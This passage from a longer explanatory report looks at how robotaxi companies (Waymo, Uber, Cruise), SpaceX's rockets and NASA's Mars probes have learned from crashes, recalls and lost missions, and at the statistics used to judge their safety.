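This result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. It also depends on the cars being 10% safer when they go on sale. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with the same confidence as in the last row of the table would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Kalra acknowledged this difficulty, asking how anyone would know that the cars had reached a given level of safety before they were in wide use. Her model makes a good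 case against demanding near-perfection, but it does not resolve Koopman's doubt that anyone can tell whether a new car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than a human driver.

The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the 20-year delay in the second scenario. Waiting two more years for better evidence would presumably lead to far fewer deaths than waiting 20. A fatal crash could also set the technology back. Kalra warned that a public backlash against even a relatively safe car might halt the industry, which could lead to the greatest loss of life of all.

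RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car. It said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the report, which was peer reviewed.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now has by far the best evidence, because it publishes its driverless mileage and most other companies do not. Its cars drove these 271.3 million miles, counted to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison covers every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

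| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact, so they include only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Results for single cities are less certain. For example, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

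The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer involving pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo pools results from all its software releases, so years of good results could mask a bad recent release. Comparing successive editions of the figures is a partial check. The reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes were both 82% in March and in June. If the latest 50 million miles had been much worse than the earlier ones, the June reductions would have been smaller.

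Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the benchmark includes both cars' miles, so counting the collision once would understate the human crash rate.

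Police records miss many injuries, so Waymo also raises the benchmark for reported injuries, assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, tested Waymo's claim with a different method. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), starts from federal reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes, across all companies, met that standard.

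Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), an 81% reduction. Waymo's own figure is very close, at 82%, even though the two human benchmarks differ greatly. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS team put it at 1.49, without adjusting for unreported crashes or for particular districts.

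The agreement is reassuring, but the study's results were weaker in some cities. For crashes of all severities, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Only three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset shows 86% fewer crashes with injured cyclists.

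Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving better. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether its car is occupied, fell by about as much as injuries did.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many older cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human-driven cars from recent model years, so old cars cannot explain most of the difference. Data on how far people drive while drunk are much harder to find. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how robotaxis affect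 its casualty figures, but that comparison is much less useful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one.

The results may not carry over to other companies, new cities or winter weather either. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had cited the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

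### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that calculation applies only if there were no deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its published results and gives no separate count. It says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, but Waymo has driven most of its miles since then.

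The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's streets because it includes freeways and country roads. The IIHS figures allow a rough local comparison. In the areas studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

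If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as those drivers, the chance of at most one fatal crash would be about 2%, and the chance of at most two would be about 6%. Waymo's record would therefore pass the usual 95% test with zero or one fatal crash, but not with two or three. Even a pass would be provisional, because this benchmark leaves out Atlanta and isn't matched to the districts where Waymo drives.

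The evidence on serious injuries is much firmer than the evidence on deaths, and it makes it likely that self-driving cars reduce deaths too, because many crashes that seriously injure people could also have killed them. The main reason for caution is that a software update can put the same new fault in every car in the fleet, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver. If the fault appeared only in rare situations at high speed, a long record of avoiding ordinary collisions would give little warning of it.

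## Self-driving cars: crashes, recalls and bans

A robotaxi company can correct a software fault in every car at once if someone notices the fault and the company is still operating. Uber and General Motors, which owned the robotaxi company Cruise, each gave up its robotaxi programme in the years after a single serious crash. Waymo has corrected many faults and kept growing, but its cars went on passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after updates meant to prevent both.

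### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, published its findings in 2019.

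The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to brake. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Once the software registered an emergency, it waited a second before braking, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was in control.

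The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its drivers. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, yet Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. The safety driver was there to make the software's failures recoverable, so the cut weakened the main protection for everyone else on the road.

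Arizona suspended Uber's tests within days of the crash. Uber closed its programme there, resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December and agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. The crash was not the only reason for the sale, as the unit was also losing a lot of money. In 2025 Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta.

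### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after such a collision. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the woman was underneath the car, and it dragged her 20 feet as it drove towards the kerb, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

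Cruise staff met officials the next day and tried to play them a video of the whole event, but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned about the dragging later from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information.

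Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars, whose software it had changed so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Its chief executive resigned the same month. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business because of the time and money still needed and growing competition.

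Cruise corrected the technical fault within weeks, but that wasn't enough to save its business. A regulator that lets a company learn from failures on public roads has to rely on the company to report them, and Cruise had given the regulator a reason to distrust its reports.

The crash contributed to the end of Cruise's programme, but the rest of the industry carried on. It delayed Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, only briefly. In early 2024 another Californian regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, put Waymo's expansion on hold, and The Verge mentions the Cruise crash as one source of public concern at the time. The commission approved the expansion the following month, including driving at up to 65 miles per hour on freeways.

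### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) extended. Waymo's cars began to break this rule more often in the autumn of 2025. The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

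Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In mid-September Waymo widely installed a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room. The feature was old but had not caused this behaviour before. Koopman had warned about this kind of new defect, and it appeared after Waymo had passed 100 million miles, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

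Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event, on 22 September. An Atlanta television station also broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the investigation to media reports. Waymo first said that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Also in October, Waymo's engineers found the fault in the new release while looking into a rise in such events.

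Waymo decided on 30 October to correct the software without waiting for the next scheduled release, and it updated the cars in steps between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a legal notice about a defect that Waymo said it had already corrected. American law requires manufacturers to report a safety defect even after fixing it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* (2025).

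By then the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, including one while a student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district that its updates would fix the problem, according to The Robot Report. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates installed by 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

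The district recorded another violation in early December and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Waymo declined. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this, because the mistake was the assistant's.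 Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

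Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, whereas NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the update, and Waymo's fleet grew in the meantime. There could therefore have been more incidents after the update even if each car passed fewer buses. But a remedy should have ended the violations, and the update clearly did not.

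Waymo's reply is encouraging, but a car is cited only if a police officer or a camera catches it, and the first known event in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. Violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses, before and after the update, would be much better evidence.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had permission to use freeways in parts of California from March 2024, but it did not offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025, when it started in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, noted that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction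 and police activity can differ from those on ordinary streets.

Construction and police activity did turn out to be the problem. The table combines Waymo's summer recall filing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) with two press accounts of its November filing (Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026, and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*).

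| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again; began updating the software on 16 June; began returning to freeways on 25 June |
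| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times | Limited the cars' freeway operations on 6 November |
| 9 November | Cars entered closed lanes three more times | Added further limits on 10 and 11 November |

Waymo attributed the events in May to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Separately, Waymo made more remote help available to cars that entered one.

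On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", particularly where construction crews were working. Unlike Waymo's passengers, those crews had not chosen to be exposed to the cars. The department noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and attempts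 to correct the problem.

Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets in California and took its driverless cars off freeways in other states as well. On 19 November it filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes. The temporary remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), and Rivers reported no change by 30 November.

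Waymo filed another recall for the same cars that day. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The software recognised an officer's signal to stop, and the car stopped. When passing traffic hid the officer from the car's sensors, the software no longer followed the command, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

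### What limited the harm

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the 11 entries into closed lanes that autumn. These near misses give little assurance that the next one will also end without a collision. By the zero-failure formula, 11 entries without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. Even that assumes the entries were independent, which they are not when several cars enter the same closure.

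Gradual expansion reduced the chances of something worse. When California imposed its ban, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five metropolitan areas. Permits also control where its cars may go within a state. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that until 21 November 2025, Waymo's permit for southern California mainly covered Los Angeles within its city limits. But gradual expansion makes people safer only if companies and regulators use the early results before taking the next step. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo expanded its service area in California in August 2026, between the June update and the November ban.

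Fleet-wide updates also helped. Waymo owns its cars, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of owners to bring them in, and the school-bus update reached every affected car in 12 days. The same update system had also spread the fault. Installing a new release on part of the fleet first limits this risk, but an error that appears only around school buses may not show up until the release is widespread.

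An update can also restrict what the cars do while engineers work on a full fix. After Waymo's cars drove into flooded roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). These limits evidently left gaps, because Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars entered flooded streets, CBS News reports.

Compulsory reporting works best for crashes. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The federal crash-reporting order does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, the evidence that these violations continued after the update came from cameras that the school district had mounted on its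 buses.

California's DMV could also stop one kind of driving without closing the whole service. It had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but it only added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit. A narrower power is easier to use early because it disrupts the company and its passengers less, and it still gives Waymo a strong reason to solve the problem. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomes the firmer approach and points out that losing freeways hurts Waymo's valuable airport business. The Austin school district, by contrast, could only ask Waymo to stop during school travel hours, and Waymo refused.

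### Correcting faults one by one

Waymo described its two November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology, in a statement quoted by Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) lists three earlier recalls, over a towed vehicle, a utility pole, and gates and chains. Including its recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo has made at least eight since February 2024.

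In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that this way of working misses the causes that failures share. Most of them work at Nvidia, which sells technology for self-driving cars. They propose that developers start from written requirements, such as driving rules and safety guidelines, and list the conditions a car has to handle. When a car fails, developers would identify the condition responsible and improve the car's behaviour across that whole condition. After a crash with a parked fire engine, for example, they would work on every kind of public service vehicle that stops in traffic, including school buses.

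Their mathematical model shows why this could be faster. Suppose that a car would fail in M different situations, all equally likely, and that it meets one situation in each round of use. If it fails, the developer corrects that situation with probability p. When s situations remain uncorrected, the chance of meeting and correcting one of them in a given round is p × s/M, so the average wait is M/(p × s) rounds. Adding up the waits from the first correction to the last gives

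(M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

With 1,000 situations and a 50% chance that each attempted correction succeeds, correcting them all takes about 15,000 rounds on average. The last ten situations take up 39% of those rounds because the car rarely meets them.

Suppose that the 1,000 situations fall into 100 groups of ten, and that one successful correction fixes a whole group. The same formula applies with 100 in place of 1,000. Even if each attempt succeeds only 25% of the time, correcting all the groups takes about 2,100 rounds. The group approach is faster at any success rate above about 3.5%, but it has no advantage if the situations have nothing in common.

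The model illustrates how much depends on shared causes, but it assumes that these causes exist and that developers can identify them. It also assumes that corrections never create new faults, although the school-bus problem began with a correction that did. Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure needs a quick, specific correction, and that when failures are few or unrelated, correcting them individually may be enough.

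Their main example is weaker than their mathematics. They contrast a fatal 2023 crash between a Tesla and a fire engine with a 2025 crash near a school bus that they call potentially fatal, but the 2025 crash was a demonstration with child-sized dummies. They use the lack of later reports of crashes with fire engines to infer that Tesla had specifically corrected that problem.

Waymo's record supports the criticism better. Its cars failed to obey a school bus's stop arm, a row of cones and an officer's raised hand, all of which temporarily close a road that may look open. In two of the recalls, the software also gave too much weight to a competing aim, making way for a bus in one case and avoiding other freeway hazards in the other. An engineer who saw the school-bus fault as a problem with temporary closures in general might have looked for problems at construction sites before April 2026.

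The technical causes varied, though. The software mispredicted what a bus would do, failed to recognise some construction zones and did not keep following an officer's command when he was hidden from view. A remote assistant gave a wrong answer. No single fix would have addressed all of these problems, and their common features are much easier to see in hindsight.

Remote assistance is another weak point in several kinds of failure. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, describes a power cut that put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Waymo's cars should have treated each dark signal as a stop where drivers take turns, but many froze and overwhelmed the remote staff with requests. Cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The journalist Andrew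 Hawkins points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the delay in reaching a remote assistant matters more on freeways because the car is moving so fast.

The June update is the hardest case for the critics because it covered recognition, priorities, speed and the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, rather than just one ramp or one arrangement of cones. Kreitmann had also identified construction and police activity as concerns before the public service began. Waymo had therefore recognised the right category of problem and tried to correct it broadly, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. To benefit from identifying a shared problem, a company must also be able to test whether it has solved it.

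The DMV now requires Waymo to show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to California's freeways. In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Uber relied on the same safeguard in Tempe, so the safety of these tests depends on how well Waymo supervises its staff.

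## Test rockets and space probes

A company can launch a test rocket over the sea with nobody on board, so a failure need not hurt anyone. SpaceX has taken advantage of this more than any other rocket maker, and it flies prototypes it expects to lose. A team that builds a space probe usually launches only one and can never retrieve it. Rocket and probe engineers have both found that parts that worked on the ground behaved differently in flight. SpaceX could usually fix the part and launch another rocket.

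### Falcon 1

SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches. In March 2006 a corroded nut let fuel leak, and the fire shut down the engine about half a minute after lift-off. A year later, sloshing propellant made the upper stage swing about until its engine cut out short of orbit. On 3 August 2008 the lower stage bumped into the upper stage just after they separated.

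The third rocket failed because its new engine kept producing slight thrust for a moment after shutdown. Engineers had missed this on the test stand because the leftover pressure in the engine was lower than the surrounding air pressure. At high altitude, there was almost no air to mask the thrust. SpaceX lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and the fourth rocket reached orbit eight weeks later.

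Elon Musk had put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX and budgeted for three launches. He has said the fourth used the last of the money. In December 2008 NASA awarded the company a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

SpaceX recovered from its first three launch failures, but a fourth would probably have ended the company, so trial and error had still led to a critical try. The fourth launch succeeded, but one success is weak evidence that a company can safely plan to learn by failing. Virgin Orbit, a rival launch company, filed for bankruptcy three months after a failed launch in January 2023.

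### Starship

Starship consists of a booster and an upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship. The company wants to catch both in mechanical arms on the launch tower so that it can reuse them. It first tested the ship alone. According to Spaceflight Now's *Musk says methane leak doomed latest Starship test flight* (2021), SpaceX lost four ships in a row between December 2020 and March 2021, to faults that included low tank pressure, an engine that failed to relight and a methane leak that started a fire. The fifth landed intact that May.

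By mid-November 2026 the complete rocket had flown 15 times, always without a crew.

| Flights | Dates | Booster | Ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | April 2023 to March 2024 | Lost on all three | Lost on all three |
| 4 to 6 | June to November 2024 | One caught; two controlled splashdowns | Three controlled splashdowns |
| 7 to 9 (redesigned ship) | January to May 2025 | Two caught; one lost | Lost on all three |
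| 10 and 11 | August and October 2025 | Two controlled splashdowns | Two controlled splashdowns |
| 12 and 13 (both stages redesigned) | May and July 2026 | Both hit the sea at high speed | Two controlled splashdowns |
| 14 and 15 | September and November 2026 | One controlled splashdown; one aborted catch | One controlled splashdown; one caught |

On Starship's Flight 1, leaking propellant caught fire and cut the flight computer's connection to the engines, according to Space Explored. The Flight 2 booster probably failed because of a blocked filter on an oxygen line, Space Launch Schedule reports. SpaceX had identified the right cause, but its first improvements to the filtering were too weak, and blockages shut down engines early on Flight 3 as well. It added more filtering, and the next booster came down under control.

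The redesigned ship then failed three times. On Flight 7 it vibrated several times more strongly than it had in testing, which led to leaks and fires, according to *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. The Space Bucket's *We Now Know Exactly What Caused The Loss of Starship Flight 8* reports that SpaceX blamed that loss on a hardware failure in an engine and ran more than 100 long engine firings to study it. On Flight 9 a part that feeds gas into the fuel tank broke. The Spokesman-Review reports that SpaceX ran a redesigned version for more than ten times its expected life without damage.

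Observers disagree about whether these were separate problems. Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* describes the same kind of mishap on all three flights, with leaks, fires and explosions in the fuel system. SpaceX maintained that the failures on Flights 7 and 8 had different causes, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's Starship rocket loses control on its 9th launch* (2025). Both descriptions can be right, as with Waymo's various failures at temporary road closures. If different parts can leak into the same enclosed space, protecting that space against any leak may help more than fixing each part. SpaceX tried this after Flight 7 by adding vents and a nitrogen system to suppress fires, but it still lost the next ship.

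SpaceX's Starship met its main objectives on Flight 10. In a post quoted by The Space Review, Shana Diez, the company's director of Starship flight reliability, credited the lessons of the previous four vehicle failures, one of which happened on the ground.

In May 2026 SpaceX introduced a third version of the rocket. On its first flight, the booster suffered heat damage when the ship fired its engines to separate, and incorrect engine alarm settings added to the problems. The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX clears Starship mishap probe before next test flight this week* reports that SpaceX identified four corrective actions. The next booster still lost engines during its landing burn. Flight 14 reached orbit in September and released 26 working satellites.

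On Starship Flight 15, in November, the booster aborted its planned catch and exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*. *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* reports that SpaceX blamed a guidance issue, while *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (Sexton, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk blamed low propellant. After a 22.5-hour flight, the tower caught the ship for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

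Each major redesign brought back failures that SpaceX seemed to have overcome, much as a software update can make a robotaxi's past mileage weaker evidence of its safety. Some lessons carried over, as the third version's ship came down under control on every flight, but its booster did worse than the older boosters that SpaceX had caught three times.

SpaceX had spent over $15 billion on Starship by July 2026. NASA's Space Launch System, a large moon rocket, reached orbit on its first launch in 2022, after more than a decade of development that cost over $20 billion. The rockets are not directly equivalent, because NASA's is not reusable, but NASA's launch shows that engineers can get a large rocket into orbit on the first attempt. SpaceX chose to learn from failures because it expected that to be faster and cheaper than preventing them all in advance.

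### Debris, diverted flights and the regulator

SpaceX pays for the rockets it loses, but its failed Starship tests have also affected people who have no part in them. Flight 1 destroyed the launch pad and threw rock and sand for miles, according to Payload's *SpaceX conducts second Starship flight test ending in loss*. Patton (2025) reports in *FAA Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation Closed* that debris from Flight 7 caused minor damage to one vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands but injured nobody. The break-up of Flight 8 disrupted about 240 airline flights and forced more than two dozen to divert, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US FAA approves licence modifications for SpaceX Starship Flight 9 mission* (2025).

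Harm near the launch site has received less attention. Michigan Public reports that federal and Texas agencies fined SpaceX about $150,000 over wastewater, and that a conservation group found that launches had destroyed vulnerable shorebirds' nests.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, can ground a rocket after a mishap. SpaceX leads the investigation, while the FAA oversees it and must approve the final report and the corrections, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). After Starship's Flight 1, the FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions, including a stronger launch pad, more design reviews and more testing of the system that destroys an off-course rocket. On that flight, the rocket stayed intact for about 40 seconds after the system activated. SpaceX had to complete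 every action that affected public safety before it could fly again, and seven months passed between the first two flights.

The FAA approved Flight 9 while the Flight 8 investigation was still open. It can do this if it finds that the systems involved in the mishap do not endanger the public, as Spaceflight Now's *FAA clears SpaceX to launch its 9th Starship super heavy rocket* (2025) explains. It also extended the zone closed to aircraft from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles, KEYT reports. SpaceX had to launch outside peak hours and carry $500 million of liability insurance, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*. Britain asked for a route change to protect Caribbean territories, according to *SpaceX gets updated Starship launch license but still awaits Flight 9 approval*. In the same month, the FAA raised SpaceX's launch limit in Texas from five a year to 25.

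These conditions let SpaceX keep testing while reducing the chance that debris would hit anyone, but a wider closed zone makes more aircraft wait or fly around it. The FAA also exempts some losses from investigation in advance. According to The Space Review, it did not require an investigation into the loss of the Flight 9 booster because it had already approved an exception for damage caused by the test. That seems reasonable when a company deliberately pushes a booster to its limits over an empty stretch of sea.

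It would be much less reasonable over land, where SpaceX increasingly needs to fly. A returning ship has to cross Mexico to reach the tower in Texas, and if it broke up as the one on Flight 7 did, its debris could fall on towns. The FAA expects such returns to affect about 3,700 nautical miles of air routes over Mexico and four American states, and to require ground stops at airports. SpaceX attempted its first return only after five ships in a row had come down under control in the ocean.

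### Viking 1

NASA's Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in July 1976 for a mission planned to last 90 days. It was still working six years later, though its batteries were wearing out. Controllers could change its software by radio, and on 11 November 1982 they sent an update to improve battery charging. The update overwrote data that the lander needed to point its antenna. Controllers spent months trying to restore contact by guessing where the antenna might be pointing, without success.

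*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay that uses space missions as analogies for AI, rightly concludes from this that operators can correct many faults by sending software to a probe, but they can't physically reach it, and a fault in the means of correction can be permanent. The essay wrongly describes the antenna as pointing at the orbiter. NASA had shut down Viking 1's orbiter in 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. The shutdown had also removed a possible second route for commands.

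If a bad update crashes a phone app and stops it from downloading the next one, the user can delete the app and install it again. Spacecraft engineers have to build in a way to recover before launch, such as a timer that switches to a backup radio or a simple recovery program if no command arrives for several days. They can repair a probe's software from Earth only if the probe can still receive commands. Voyager 1 still could in 2024, when NASA engineers restored readable data from it at a distance of about 24 billion kilometres by moving some of its software out of a failed memory chip.

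### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million and permanently lost contact with it on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Controllers had switched off the transmitter to protect it from the shock of small explosive valves opening, so the probe sent no data about its failure, and NASA's investigation board could not be certain of the cause.

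The board thought a burst pipe in the propulsion system was the most likely explanation. During the 11-month flight, oxidiser had probably seeped past valves and condensed in cold pipes. When the probe began to pressurise its tanks with helium, the gas pushed the oxidiser into contact with the fuel, and the reaction burst the pipe. The leak would have set the probe spinning, so it could no longer point its solar panels at the Sun, and the fuel could have damaged its electronics. According to the essay, the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but on the board's account the pipe burst before the engine fired.

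As the essay argues, no test on Earth could have faithfully reproduced 11 months of leakage in weightlessness and vacuum, but engineers didn't have to reproduce the whole flight to avoid the failure. NASA had adapted much of the design from satellites that orbit the Earth, which usually pressurise their tanks soon after launch. Mars Observer waited 11 months, long enough for a tiny leak to matter. The board criticised NASA for relying too heavily on designs and procedures from such different missions. An engineer who had questioned the long wait could have proposed tighter valves or earlier pressurisation.

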